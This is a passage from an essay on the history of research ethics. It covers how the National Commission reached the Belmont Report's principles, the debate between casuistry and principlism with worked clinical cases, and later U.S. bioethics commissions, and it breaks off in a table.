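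When Beauchamp arrived, he asked the staff director, Michael Yesley, what the three principles meant. Yesley replied that he was not sure he or the commissioners knew, and that it was Beauchamp's job to find out. Beauchamp talked to members and staff and threw away much of the earlier drafting. The commissioners found his version too philosophical for review board members, so he took out the references to Kant and Mill.

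As Beauchamp remembered it, the members agreed completely on the three words but left open what the words meant and how the principles related to one another. He thought the first principle combined respect for the choices of people who can decide for themselves with protection of people who cannot, and he wanted to put the second under beneficence. Kenneth Ryan, the chairman, did not want to reopen the subject, so the Belmont Report treats protecting people who cannot decide for themselves, such as young children, as a way of respecting them.

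The finished report matches each principle to a task. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice requires fair selection of subjects. Congress had named all three tasks in the 1974 Act, so they were on the commissioners' agenda before the principles were. This fits Jonsen's view that the principles organized work already under way, but it does not show that members had been doing that work without principles in mind.

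The section on research and practice developed differently. In 1975 Levine wrote that nobody could divide the activities of health professionals into two mutually exclusive classes, and he gave the commissioners awkward cases, such as innovative treatments, which they debated over several meetings. At the retreat, a subcommittee under Donald Seldin nevertheless wrote that research and accepted practice were separate activities, even when doctors carried out both at once. The commissioners set the text aside for a year, and it entered the Belmont draft word for word in December 1977. Later drafts cut it from four pages to four short paragraphs.

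Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, reconstructed this history from the commission's papers and transcripts. They call the resulting distinction a practical and politically astute compromise. Many commissioners were alarmed by how many treatments doctors used without good evidence, but they had no authority to investigate medical practice. Commission member Robert Cooke said that if Congress had tried to give them that authority, the fuss would have kept it from creating the commission. Here the members moved from hard cases to a clean definition, in large part for political reasons.

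Jonsen and Beauchamp gave different accounts of the final drafting session. Jonsen told OHRP that the last round of cutting took place at his home in San Francisco, where he typed with Yesley, Brady, Lebacqz and Toulmin around him. He did not mention Beauchamp being there. Beauchamp remembered going over every word with Toulmin and Jonsen one day in a meeting room at the National Institutes of Health, and he believed that the commissioners made no changes after that. Both sessions may have taken place.

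The location has no bearing on how the commissioners reasoned, but two careful men disagreed about it after twenty-six years, so their recollections of what persuaded other people deserve some caution. They also disagreed about who wrote the reports, which matters more. Jonsen said that the commissioners wrote them themselves. Beauchamp said that each report had a primary author on the staff, and that Barbara Mishkin often wrote more of the text than anyone else. The more the staff wrote, the more likely it is that the reasons in the reports are justifications written after the members had decided.

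### Which account fits the evidence?

The report on fetal research is the best early evidence because the commissioners delivered it in May 1975, nine months before the retreat and before Beauchamp joined the staff. According to *Respect* (2004), an article on the history of that idea in bioethics, the commissioners already named beneficence, justice and respect for persons in the report. They also wrote that the integrity of the individual comes before the good of society, and that nobody may impose manifest risks on subjects who have not consented. They added a further principle, "respect for the human character of the fetus", and deliberately left open whether a fetus is a person.

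This counts heavily against Toulmin's claim that the search for principles came only afterwards, and that each member then found different ones. The commissioners published a common set of principles within six months of their first meeting. It is less clear that the principles led them to their rules. The added principle seems written to fit the problem at hand, and the report does not elaborate on it.

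Their dispute about planned abortions also did not fit the pattern Toulmin described. The commissioners agreed on a principle, equal protection for the fetus, but disagreed about a case, the drug whose harm would appear only after the abortion. *Respect* attributes the disagreement to different assessments of harm rather than different ideas of respect.

The report on children gives both sides some support. The comparison with skiing and contact sports helped end the deadlock, which supports Toulmin. But he said the commissioners came close to agreement on difficult classes of cases, and agreeing on this one took them a year. Jonsen said they almost reached a dead end over emergencies because research like the work on preventing polio appeared to go against all their principles, so they left such cases to be decided as they arose. They could not have run into that difficulty without some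 shared principles, but they would not have left the question open if they had simply deduced their answers from principles.

Toulmin and Beauchamp disagreed even about the clearest case, Tuskegee. Toulmin said it gave the commissioners an undoubtedly wicked example to compare with harder ones. Beauchamp called it a big red flag but doubted that it did much to help them decide what researchers might do to fetuses, children or prisoners. Jonsen remembered Tuskegee as a constant echo, which is closer to Toulmin's view, but it could have influenced the commissioners in that way without their comparing cases in detail.

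The commission held 43 meetings, and Beauchamp estimated that the discussion of the Belmont Report would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript. That seems very little if principles mattered to the members as much as he believed. He and Jonsen said that the members regarded the report as secondary to the recommendations, which they expected to become regulations. But people don't usually spend long discussing what they already accept. The low page count is a problem for Toulmin too, because a group that became confused whenever it discussed principles should have left more evidence of that in the transcripts. Toulmin may have been thinking of private conversations.

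The principles fit every report, but that is also weak evidence for Beauchamp's view that they produced the reports, because he made the principles fit. He said that while drafting the Belmont Report he constantly went back to the earlier reports to make sure that nothing in it was inconsistent with them. Because of its date, the fetal report is not open to this objection.

Much of the conflict between Toulmin's and Beauchamp's accounts arises because they used the word "principles" for different things. Toulmin meant the foundations of a whole moral outlook, such as a Catholic's belief that God created human beings for a purpose. Beauchamp meant requirements such as respect for persons, which a Catholic and a humanist can both accept while disagreeing about why persons deserve respect. The commissioners could therefore have agreed on Beauchamp's three principles and still been unable, as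 Toulmin said, to agree on the reasons behind them.

Toulmin's claim remains important in a weaker form. Agreeing on the words "respect for persons" does not settle whether a child with leukemia may undergo an extra spinal tap for research, and the commissioners did settle questions of that kind. But they also shared three principles and a horror of sacrificing individuals to society, which is more common ground than his story of Catholics and humanists suggests. A chapter on moral epistemology published by the National Academies overstates the role of principles when it describes those in the Belmont Report as the basis for the commission's recommendations. The members had not agreed on what those principles meant when they wrote most of the recommendations.

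### Jonsen's middle view

In his 1998 talk, Jonsen said that the commissioners believed as principlists, who reason from a few general principles, but worked as casuists, who reason from cases. He said they regarded their principles as "prima facie", meaning that each holds unless a particular case gives a strong enough reason against it. For example, a researcher must get consent, but the members would consider an exception in rare and specific circumstances. In his 2004 interview, he compared the principles to the Bill of Rights, which does not rank the rights it lists. When two rights conflict, a court decides between them on the facts of the case.

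This is a considerable retreat from *The Abuse of Casuistry*, in which Jonsen and Toulmin denied that the members shared any set of principles. By 1998 Jonsen thought the three principles were the right ones, and enough for the ethics of research. He wanted them stated firmly, without mentioning balancing, because he feared that unscrupulous people would treat balancing as permission to make exceptions for their own benefit. He thought that people needed to argue for and against exceptions in person, and that casuistry did not work well on paper.

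His view fits the evidence better than the other two. It accounts for the principles in the 1975 report, the comparisons in the report on children, and the decision to leave emergencies to a future national board. Its weakness is that a principlist can accept nearly all of it. Beauchamp too said that none of the three principles automatically overrides another, and that one must weigh them afresh in each deliberation. If doing that makes someone a casuist, the two men hardly disagree about the commission's practice.

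They can still disagree about what a group should do when a principle conflicts with a confident judgment about a case. Jonsen and Toulmin wrote that the members' certainty lay in the cases, so a principle that gave the wrong answer should give way. Someone who trusts principles more would sometimes doubt the judgment instead. In the 1940s, for example, many people confidently praised research on prisoners, and the commissioners came to distrust that confidence after considering whether a prisoner's consent was free. Toulmin himself said in 2004 that the members had been too easily satisfied with their formulation of the principles and had not examined closely enough how to balance them in practice.

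### What evidence would decide the matter

The commission's transcripts would be more useful than further recollections. Beauchamp and Saghai used them to trace the argument about research and practice, and someone could do the same for the deadlock over children. The moments when a member changed position would be the most revealing. If Toulmin was right, members should have moved closer to agreement after someone compared cases, and moved apart or stayed put after someone invoked a principle. If Beauchamp was right, they should have rejected some appealing comparisons for violating a principle, and revised rules that had seemed acceptable in the case at hand.

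Successive drafts of the reports would provide another test. The commissioners were still working on prisoners and children when they chose the three principles in February 1976. If the recommendations on children changed after that date in ways that the principles explain, the principles had some influence. If the recommendations stayed the same while the staff rewrote the chapter that justified them, Toulmin's suspicion that the principles came in later would be much more plausible.

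Neither test could capture all of the commissioners' reasoning. They met in public, where people may give the reasons they expect others to accept. By Beauchamp's account, most of the hours of work were spent in the staff offices and in meetings between Yesley and Ryan, which the members never saw.

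## How does reasoning from cases work?

Jonsen traced *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) to a conversation with Toulmin on a flight they took for the commission. Toulmin mentioned how readily the commissioners agreed about cases, which reminded Jonsen of the old-fashioned casuistry he had learned in his Jesuit training. They applied to the National Endowment for the Humanities for money to study casuistry, and the book was the result. *Is Casuistry a Method or an Attitude?* (Yoshimitsu and Oshiro, 2021) quotes this recollection, in which Jonsen dated the flight to 1973 or 1974. He was probably off by a year or so, since the commissioners did not take office until December 1974.

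Jonsen and Toulmin defined casuistry as the analysis of moral issues using paradigms and analogies to reach an expert opinion about whether someone has a particular obligation and how strict it is. Casuists state these opinions as rules that are "general but not universal or invariable", because the rules hold with certainty only in typical conditions. Tallmon's encyclopedia article *Casuistry* (2001) points out that the old casuists used their method but never explained it, so the steps below are a modern reconstruction.

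### One refusal, three patients

Suppose a forty-year-old woman has lost a great deal of blood in a road accident. She will almost certainly live if doctors give her a transfusion and die if they don't. She refuses because she is a Jehovah's Witness, and her denomination forbids transfusions. She is alert and can explain what will happen to her.

A casuist first decides what kind of case this is. It could be a suicide, which most people think a bystander should prevent, or a refusal of treatment. The choice determines which other cases the casuist compares it with. This patient wants to live and would accept any treatment except blood, so refusal of treatment fits better.

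The casuist then looks for the paradigm case of that kind. According to Townsley's *Casuistry* (2003), a short summary of the method, Jonsen described a paradigm as a case so simple that "any reasonable person would recognize the right or wrong" in it. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology*, a teaching guide, adds that professionals or the public should largely agree on how to resolve it. The woman's refusal is itself a paradigm by these standards, because the facts are clear and American doctors and judges generally agree that nobody may transfuse a patient like her by force.

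The next step is to identify the maxims, the short, rule-like sayings that bear on the case. Two of Tallmon's examples apply here, "do no harm" and the maxim that patients should have autonomy in matters of treatment. Jonsen thought a moral dilemma consisted of conflicting maxims surrounded by the circumstances of the case. In the woman's case autonomy prevails, because the harm falls on someone who understands it and has chosen to accept it. Autonomy need not prevail in every case. Keenan (1996), in *The Return of Casuistry*, calls maxims rules of thumb, which guide deliberation but do not allow anyone to deduce the right answer.

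The casuist can now vary the circumstances. Spohn (1993), in *The Magisterium and Morality*, gives the traditional list: who, what, when, where, why, how, and by what means. Suppose first that a man with the same injury also refuses blood, but he is confused, believes the nurses are poisoning him, and cannot say what will happen without the transfusion.

Then suppose that someone else refuses on the patient's behalf. This happened in Kanagawa, Japan, in 1985, when a ten-year-old boy reached a hospital after a traffic accident, bleeding heavily. His parents were Jehovah's Witnesses and refused a transfusion, and he died five hours later. Yoshimitsu and Oshiro report that the doctors thought a transfusion on arrival would have saved him.

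The confused man says the same words as the woman, but her refusal counted because she understood it and it expressed her own values. His refusal has neither feature, so the analogy fails on the points that matter most. If he carries a card refusing blood that he signed while he could think clearly, his case is much closer to hers. The cases still differ because nobody can ask him whether he has changed his mind.

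Like the woman and unlike the confused man, the boy's parents fully understood the decision. But she was risking her own life, while they were risking their son's. A casuist would look for a closer comparison, such as parents who refuse to feed a child. That comparison is also imperfect, because doctors normally need parents' permission to treat a child, so intermediate cases help. Parents may refuse an operation to straighten a child's nose, and probably also a grueling treatment with little chance of success. The transfusion is unlike both because it is simple and very likely to save the child's life. The case would have been much harder if the boy, who was also a believer, had been sixteen and had refused for himself.

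A casuist might end with verdicts like these:

| Patient | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alert adult who refuses | Do not transfuse | Very high |
| Confused adult, earlier wishes unknown | Transfuse | High |
| Confused adult with a signed card | Do not transfuse | Moderate |
| Ten-year-old whose parents refuse | Transfuse | High |
| Sixteen-year-old who refuses, as do the parents | Unsettled | Low |

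The answer includes a degree of confidence, which depends on how close the case is to the nearest clear one. The ten-year-old's situation is very different from the alert woman's but close to that of a neglected child. Jonsen arranged cases about ending life support in a similar way, starting with a brain-dead patient, whom nobody has a duty to treat, followed by patients in a persistent vegetative state and then patients with diminished mental capacity. People agree about the first case and disagree more about each later one.

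Jonsen and Toulmin thought a verdict's strength came from "accumulating many parallel, complementary considerations", like the strands of a rope, rather than from any single argument. A new fact can still overturn the verdict.

*Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* explains that Jonsen's version, which he modeled on the moral theologians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, compares a case with one paradigm and a series of other cases. Other casuists start from two or more paradigms. Keenan, for example, imagines Simon, a healthy 29-year-old with HIV who applies to join a Catholic religious order, and compares his case with two paradigms. One is the thorough physical examination that orders already require of candidates, which few people question. The other is a poor school district that tests would-be teachers for HIV to reject the expensive ones, which Keenan takes to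 be wrong.

Like the examiners, the order needs members who will stay well through years of training and ministry. But if it rejected Simon, it would, like the school district, be excluding someone because of an illness he might develop much later. Keenan concludes that the order cannot reject Simon automatically, but he goes no further, because the committee does not yet know when Simon caught the virus or what the order can afford. He also admits that the choice of paradigms influences the discussion.

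### From Cicero to Pascal

Reasoning from cases, or casuistry, is much older than its bad reputation. The Roman statesman Cicero discussed cases in which one duty conflicts with another, or with self-interest. From the sixth century, churchmen wrote penitentials, handbooks for priests that listed the penance for each sin and explained how to allow for circumstances such as compulsion. Jonsen and Toulmin also gave Aristotle much of the credit. Gaffney, in *Principles, First or Last?*, a 1990 review of their book, thought they exaggerated his influence, since Christians had been practicing casuistry for centuries before they rediscovered him.

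In the sixteenth century, trade, exploration and religious conflict raised questions that the old rules did not answer. For example, a papal decree of 1237 seemed to forbid maritime insurance, but this ban was no longer workable once merchants were financing voyages across the world. Some merchants took the problem to John Mair and other scholars at the University of Paris. Keenan explains that these scholars compared the insurer, who guarantees the value of a cargo, with the ship's captain, who secures its arrival. Everyone already accepted the captain's role. The scholars found the two cases alike, so they could distinguish insurance from usury.

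English Catholics, whose priests worked in secret, asked whether a priest could lie about his identity. Their writers distinguished pretense from lying by pointing to the risen Christ, who acted as though he meant to travel on when he met his disciples on the road to Emmaus. The Jesuits needed casuistry for hearing confessions, because the existing manuals were little help with the details of people's lives. Jerome Nadal, an early Jesuit, recommended that confessors study cases for an hour a day.

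Casuistry was at its height from 1556 to 1656. That period ended with Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, which ridiculed the Jesuits. Pascal's main target was probabilism. This doctrine held that someone unsure whether a moral rule forbids an act may do it if there is a genuinely probable opinion in favor, even if the opinion against is more probable.

Scholars of the time called an argument "probable" if it had some force short of proof, not if it was likely in the modern sense. James Franklin, writing on the history of such arguments, says they distinguished intrinsic probability, which came roughly from the reasons for an opinion, from extrinsic probability, which came from the experts who held it. Extrinsic probability was easy to abuse. Yoshimitsu and Oshiro concede that some Jesuits treated one respected author as enough, and looked for an author who permitted what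 they wanted to do. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 propositions as too lax, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Casuistry*.

The English word "casuistry" appeared after Pascal's attack and was probably an insult from the start. Protestant dislike of the Catholic Church and English hostility to Spain also helped give it a bad name. In the eighteenth century, Viscount Bolingbroke wrote that casuistry "destroys, by distinctions and exceptions, all morality". Catholic moralists continued to write about cases until the 1960s, but mostly with a method Keenan calls geometric. They deduced the answer from a settled principle, whereas Mair had used one case to judge another.

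Jonsen and Toulmin took the title of *The Abuse of Casuistry* from Kenneth Kirk, an Anglican bishop, who wrote that people are justified in attacking casuistry only when they attack its abuse. Gaffney thought they were inconsistent about Pascal, since they first allowed that he may have been attacking only bad casuistry and later wrote that he rejected casuistry entirely.

### Four topics at the bedside

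Jonsen had turned to hospital practice before the book appeared. In *Clinical Ethics* (1982), he, the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade proposed that anyone facing a hard case in medicine should review four topics, always in the same order:

1. **Medical indications:** the diagnosis, the prognosis, the possible treatments and their goals.
2. **Patient preferences:** what the patient wants, and whether he understands the choice and is making it freely.
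3. **Quality of life:** how the patient experiences his life and how treatment would affect it.
4. **Contextual features:** family, law, culture, hospital policy and money.

The University of Washington's guide compares setting out the facts of a case by topic to the routine history and physical examination that medical students learn. None of the topics outweighs the others. Clinicians then ask what is at issue, what kind of case it is, whether there is a clear precedent, and whether any differences from that precedent are ethically significant.

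Tallmon describes a man with a terminal heart condition who was on a ventilator. The tube bothered him so much that doctors kept him heavily sedated, and his heart had stopped when they tried to wean him off the machine. His wife had to choose between prolonging his life in that state and letting him have a few days when he could talk to his family. She chose the few days, because "he's not really living, he's just existing".

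Under the first topic, a clinician would find that no treatment could cure him. The second is harder because he could not speak, so it depends on how well his wife knew his wishes. Her remark bears on the third topic, and under the fourth a clinician would want to know whether the hospital or the family had put pressure on her. The nearest paradigm is again the competent patient who refuses treatment, though the analogy is weaker here because someone else spoke for the patient. But she was reporting the likely wishes of an adult she knew well, and the treatment offered only more time under sedation. The parents in Kanagawa, by contrast, were deciding for a child who could have recovered.

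In 1991 Jonsen described the method in more technical terms. "Morphology" is working out the structure of a case, with its maxims at the center and its circumstances around them. "Taxonomy" is lining the case up with others. "Kinetics" is the way a judgment about one case shifts the judgment about another, as one billiard ball moves the next. An exceptional case can eventually become a paradigm. Something like this happened in Japan, where, according to Yoshimitsu and Oshiro, the cases of adult Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood helped build support for patients' right to decide.

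### Why a casuist trusts the verdict more than the theory

The method depends on Jonsen and Toulmin's claim that moral understanding lies primarily in recognizing typical cases of fairness or unfairness, cruelty or kindness, truth-telling or lying, which even a small child "knows at a glance". Spohn explains that for them these cases ground moral principles rather than just illustrate them. On the more familiar view, a philosopher establishes a theory, derives principles from it and applies them to cases.

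Utilitarians, Kantians and natural law theorists all condemn a man who beats a child for amusement, each for their own reasons. Their theories conflict on other questions, so at most one can be entirely right. Many intelligent people must therefore hold a mistaken theory, yet hardly any of them are mistaken about the beating. If someone proved that one of the theories permitted it, most of that theory's supporters would change the theory.

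This certainty covers only the typical cases. Being sure about the alert woman does not make anyone sure about the sixteen-year-old, because certainty does not carry over undiminished from case to case as it does between steps in a geometric proof. Jonsen and Toulmin thought medical diagnosis was a better model than geometry. A doctor learns typical cases of a disease, recognizes the disease in a new patient by its resemblance to them, and changes her mind if new symptoms appear. She can be surer that a patient has measles than of any explanation of how the virus causes the rash.

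The comparison with medicine shows that people can be justifiably confident without a theory. But a doctor often finds out whether she was right, because the patient recovers or gets worse, and there is no such check on a moral verdict. Gaffney complained that Jonsen and Toulmin seemed certain the commissioners had agreed on the correct answers, yet gave readers no reason to share that certainty.

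Believing that some verdicts are more certain than any theory doesn't require believing that principles come only from cases. Keenan accepts both. He expects the committee in Simon's case to be able to state a rule after it has dealt with many such applicants, though that rule could still change in light of later cases. Others think that verdicts and principles support each other. The first belief is enough to explain how a Catholic and a utilitarian can agree about a case, since each is surer of the verdict than of the outlook that is supposed to justify it.

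## How did critics and defenders of principles answer the casuists?

Casuists reason from cases that seem clear, so they will go wrong if their judgments about those cases are mistaken. In 1803 the British physician Thomas Percival wrote that if the truth might kill a patient who asked for it, telling him would be "a gross and unfeeling wrong". Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, notes that the American Medical Association modeled its first code of ethics, in 1847, on Percival's book. Doctors who agreed with Percival could have taken lying to protect a patient as a paradigm case and argued from it, by careful analogy, that surgeons may also hide the risks of an operation.

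### Whose paradigm cases?

Beauchamp thought casuists had no clear way to keep a bad initial analogy from distorting the rest of their reasoning. He blamed this weakness for the decline of casuistry after 1650, when rival casuists could easily justify opposite conclusions. He predicted that modern casuistry would fail for the same reason unless its supporters added more stable principles.

Bias can also enter when someone writes the case down. The philosopher John Arras, in *Principles and Particularity*, observed that doctors, nurses and social workers supplied most of the cases that early bioethicists discussed. A typical one concerned a "problem patient" in a Bronx hospital. He injected drugs, had HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis, and insisted on wandering the corridors. Told this way, the story raises the question of whether the staff may lock him in his room. Arras complained that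 such summaries rarely described the patient's earlier dealings with doctors or how he understood his illness. He also disliked the phrase "maternal-fetal conflict", because it draws attention away from conflicts between a pregnant woman and her doctors.

Casuists have a partial answer. Jonsen's test for a paradigm was that any reasonable person would recognize the verdict. That includes patients, so agreement among physicians in 1803 would not have been enough. Carson Strong, a medical ethicist who defends casuistry, compares each case with at least two paradigms. A committee using his version could compare a doctor's kind lie to a patient with a lawyer's hiding from a client that they are losing the case. It would then have to explain why a patient deserves less honesty than a client.

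Principles did not prevent Percival's mistake either, because he argued from them. He acknowledged the patient's right to the truth but held that the harm of telling him annulled it, appealing to "the common principles of humanity". In modern terms, he gave autonomy too little weight against the duty to do no harm. Beauchamp himself conceded that virtually every moral theory can yield more than one "right" answer. *Casuistry in medical ethics* (1994) argues that casuistry achieves much less than its advocates suppose and shares some weaknesses of the methods it was meant to replace. According to Arras, American medicine gave up lying to patients out of kindness, at least in theory, only after a long ideological struggle.

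### Cases do not describe themselves

Suppose doctors remove the feeding tube from a patient who will never regain consciousness. Some people call this killing, which likens it to homicide, and others call it mercifully ending a treatment that does no good, which likens it to switching off a ventilator. The physical facts are the same either way, so Arras argued that a casuist needs some norm of relevance to choose between the descriptions, which makes sorting cases "theory laden". He used the phrase "immaculate perception" to mock the idea that people could sort cases without such a norm.

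Beauchamp made a similar point with the example of a person who will die without another person's bone marrow. No matter how many facts a casuist adds, they don't imply that the other person ought to donate. That conclusion also requires a value premise, such as that everyone ought to help others survive in this way.

Even a patient's words need interpreting. Arras recalled the legal scholar Robert Burt's account of a badly burned man who refused treatment and asked to die. Burt suggested that the man might have been asking whether the people around him still cared about him. If so, the alert woman who refuses a blood transfusion is the wrong comparison for him, although both patients said no. Ethicists still lack a common way of describing cases. *Understanding What Clinical Ethical Cases Are* (2026), a review by a Canadian working group, reports that some speak of dilemmas, others of situations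 or stories, and that their methods also differ.

One reply is that people perceive facts and values together. Hanson thought Beauchamp's argument relied on a questionable separation of the two. Someone who sees a man beating a child for amusement sees cruelty, a word that both describes and condemns the act. This reply works well for paradigm cases but helps less with the feeding tube, where observers disagree about which word fits.

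Jonsen could accept the objection, since he already placed maxims at the center of every case. Beauchamp called this "precisely the principles paradigm, not a rival paradigm". But Arras uses "theory" to cover any general moral consideration, and a casuist who relies on the maxim "do no harm" has not become a utilitarian. The objection mainly weakens Toulmin's more extreme suggestion that principles play no real part in moral reasoning. Arras allowed that principles may begin as summaries of past verdicts, but argued that they can still guide later ones. For example, the rule against revealing patients' secrets may have grown out of particular cases, but it gives a doctor a reason to keep the next patient's secret.

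Toulmin also stressed that, as he remembered it, the commissioners looked for principles after they had settled the cases. Some opponents of ethical theory argue that a theory cannot justify a rule if people turn to it only after choosing the rule. Van der Steen and Musschenga (1992) argue in *The issue of generality in ethics* that this confuses order in time with logical order. Scientists usually know about a phenomenon before they find the law that explains it, but the law still explains it.

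The comparison with science addresses Toulmin's point about timing but not his point about certainty, because astronomers were more certain of how the planets moved than of any law proposed to explain their motion.

### Casuistry without a church

Sixteenth-century casuists and the people they advised belonged to one church, with a common doctrine and a pope who could condemn opinions that went too far. Kevin Wildes, a Catholic priest and philosopher, argued that Jonsen's casuistry grew out of that history and does not suit a secular society whose members hold many different moral views. *How Jonsen really views casuistry* (1994) replies that casuistry also has deep roots in classical thought, and that people can separate the method from Catholic theology. Cicero's casuistry supports the first claim but does little to show that the method would work among people who disagree as much as modern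 citizens do.

*Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that it probably cannot. Jonsen and Toulmin relied on *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, to get from cases to verdicts. Anyone exercising it has to consider what goods are at stake in a case as well as its details. People who disagree about the goods are unlikely to reach agreement by studying the case more closely.

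The National Commission's work partly supports each side. Its members did not share a religion, yet they agreed on nearly all their rules for children. They had more trouble with planned abortions, where they disagreed about what counts as harm to the fetus. Jonsen and Toulmin's method needs some agreement about what is good or harmful, but apparently much less than a shared religion would provide.

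Principles depend on shared culture too. Arras compared abortion law in the United States and Germany as it stood in the early 1990s. Lawmakers and judges in both countries respected a woman's autonomy, but American law gave her a nearly absolute right to decide and little help, whereas German law restricted the right more and offered services and funding to women who had abortions. A committee that appealed to the principle of autonomy would still have to decide how much weight to give autonomy and what society owed the woman.

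### How the principlists responded

Beauchamp and Childress themselves started from different moral theories. In the 1970s they taught together in an annual bioethics course at Georgetown University. Childress and Kahn recall in *In Memoriam* that the course presented Beauchamp and Childress as adversaries. Beauchamp was the rule utilitarian, who judges moral rules by their consequences, and Childress was the rule deontologist, who thinks some rules bind people for other reasons. But they were discovering that several theories led to much the same principles, so principlism itself began as an agreement between people with different theories.

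Casuists objected to a chart in Beauchamp and Childress's book that seemed to show justification running in one direction, from theories to principles to rules to verdicts. Beauchamp and Childress largely accepted the criticism. By the fourth edition, in 1994, they had rejected the idea of deducing verdicts from principles and adopted Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. They also took up specification, which the philosopher Henry Richardson had proposed in 1990.

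Specifying a principle means adding detail until it gives definite guidance about a type of situation. Beauchamp's example was a doctor who does research on her own patients. She has a duty as a scientist to produce knowledge that will help future patients, but as a clinician she must do what is best for her current ones. Beneficence supports both duties and does not rank them.

One way to specify the obligations of a doctor who also does research is to forbid doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. This removes the conflict between the two roles, but in some circumstances everyone may be better off if the same doctor does both jobs. Beauchamp therefore suggested a rule that lets a doctor do both if she fully discloses to her patients her two roles and any conflict of interest between them. This rule creates a new duty of disclosure.

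Balancing means weighing the principles against each other in a particular situation. Suppose the doctor makes the disclosure to a man so afraid of losing her care that he would agree to anything. The rule allows her to enroll him, but she still has to weigh the value of one more subject against the risk to him and the chance that his consent isn't free, and she might well leave him out. It would be hard to write a rule that captured how frightened he was. But if she kept meeting patients like him, the hospital could require somebody else to ask for their consent, and her balancing would have led to a new specification.

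Judgments about cases can also expose a bad rule. A doctor might tell men with syphilis that he is studying them as well as treating them, get their agreement, and then withhold penicillin to see how the disease develops. He has followed the disclosure rule, but almost everyone would condemn him, so the rule needs a further condition that doctors may not withhold effective treatment for the sake of research. Beauchamp, following Rawls, called such verdicts considered judgments, meaning the ones in which people have the most confidence and suspect the least bias. He also held that a well-founded principle can require people to give up a judgment, as happened with Percival's.

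Arras doubted that specification avoided the apparent arbitrariness of balancing. People must weigh the competing considerations before they can decide which exceptions to write into a rule. Van der Steen and Musschenga illustrate how close specification and balancing are. One person holds that killing is wrong but lets self-defense override the rule, and another holds that killing is wrong except in self-defense. The two positions are logically equivalent. The shorter rule is easier to remember, but the longer one states more accurately what its holder believes.

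The religion scholar Richard Miller, commenting on Arras, distinguished uncertainty about whether a rule applies from a conflict between two clear rules. More detail can resolve the uncertainty. But someone who can keep a promise to a friend only by failing in another clear duty has to sacrifice one of them, however precisely she words them. More recently, Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* examines what follows for principlism if moral knowledge cannot be fully written down as rules.

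### The attack from the side of theory

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert criticized principlism for having no theory behind it, whereas casuists had complained that it resembled deduction from a theory. In 1990 Clouser and Gert argued that the four principles were little more than chapter headings, which remind people of topics to consider but do not guide action as moral rules do. They also objected that Beauchamp and Childress did not explain how to justify a verdict when principles conflict. They thought only a more developed ethical theory could resolve such conflicts, and that principlists' answers to hard cases would remain ad hoc until they had one.

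Arras agreed that an uninterpreted principle can be empty. Three doctors may all want to act in the "best interests" of a severely impaired newborn. One might think that life is always a benefit, another that only pleasure and pain matter, and the third that a life without certain human capacities lacks dignity. They could recommend different treatments while citing the same principle.

Arras was less impressed by the proposed remedy. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory in more than two thousand years, and hospitals cannot wait for them. Utilitarians disagree among themselves about what utility is and how to measure it. People who agreed on every point of theory might still disagree about euthanasia, because they valued biological life differently or made different predictions about abuse. Arras wondered why Clouser and Gert had not supplied a theoretically justified scale for weighing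 principles if they thought Beauchamp and Childress needed one.

A commission has a further reason to avoid Clouser and Gert's solution, since members who must first agree on a theory may never get to the case. Principles and casuistry avoid this problem, but that practical advantage doesn't answer the complaint that a verdict reached without a theory may be unjustified, because a group can easily agree on something false. But Clouser and Gert can make this complaint only to the extent that their own theory is better supported than the verdicts it is meant to justify.

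### Do the two methods still differ?

Arras described a study that shows how similar the methods have become. The director of a nursing home plans to film patients with Alzheimer's disease at meals to find out why they refuse to eat. The patients cannot give informed consent.

A casuist would start from a paradigm of wrongful research, the Nazi experiments in which doctors exposed prisoners to lethal cold. The nursing home study differs in almost every respect. Its subjects are patients instead of enslaved prisoners, the researchers only watch them eat, their families have agreed, and an ethics committee oversees the work. Arras thought these differences might justify approval without the patients' own consent. A principlist would start from respect for persons and specify it to require the subject's consent or, if she cannot give it, a combination of her family's permission, low risk and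 independent oversight. These conditions correspond to the differences the casuist noted, and both approve the study.

Arras concluded that reformed principlists and moderate casuists could endorse the same account of moral reasoning. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* finds that specification and Strong's casuistry are very similar in structure and function, even though Strong had criticized specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* places casuistry and principlism toward opposite ends of one spectrum, and contrasts both with the direct application of high theory. Some philosophers go further and call casuistry and principlism virtually identical, once both sides admit they rely on practical wisdom.

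Casuists and principlists still disagree about where moral authority comes from. For Jonsen and Toulmin, a principle against cruelty gets its authority from typical cases of cruelty. A principlist can accept that children learn what cruelty is from such cases and still hold that the principle has its own authority, as part of a morality that all reasonable people share. This philosophical difference is real, but it gives them no reason to disagree about filming the patients at meals.

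The difference between principlists and casuists could matter when a confident judgment conflicts with a principle and no comparable case makes the judgment look wrong. A principlist then has a reason to reconsider that a strict casuist lacks. In practice the casuist can usually find a comparable case that casts doubt on the judgment, as with Percival and the lawyer, so the difference may more often affect how soon a group notices a mistake than whether it can notice the mistake at all.

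Someone who reasons only from cases may also go wrong about policy. Brock (1995), in *Public Moral Discourse*, points out that a person can believe a doctor would be right to end one dying patient's life and still oppose a law permitting euthanasia, because of the abuses that might follow. A casuist can allow for this by comparing laws with other laws instead of arguing directly from the patient's case to the law. The National Commission did something similar when it wrote rules for whole classes of research.

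In most other cases, how people describe the case and weigh each consideration matters more, and both methods leave that to judgment. Two casuists, or two principlists, who disagree about whether removing a feeding tube is killing will reach opposite verdicts.

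## Did later commissions agree as well?

If people who reason from cases usually reach the same verdicts as people who reason from principles, method alone is unlikely to explain why the National Commission's members agreed. Comparing the commission with its successors is a rough way to test other explanations. Between 1978 and 2017 the federal government set up at least nine more bodies to advise it on bioethics. They took up some of the same questions and included some of the same people, but they worked under different presidents and had different powers.

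| Body | Main question | Agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Advisory Board, 1978–80 | Research on in vitro fertilization | Joint conclusions, cautiously worded | The department closed the board |
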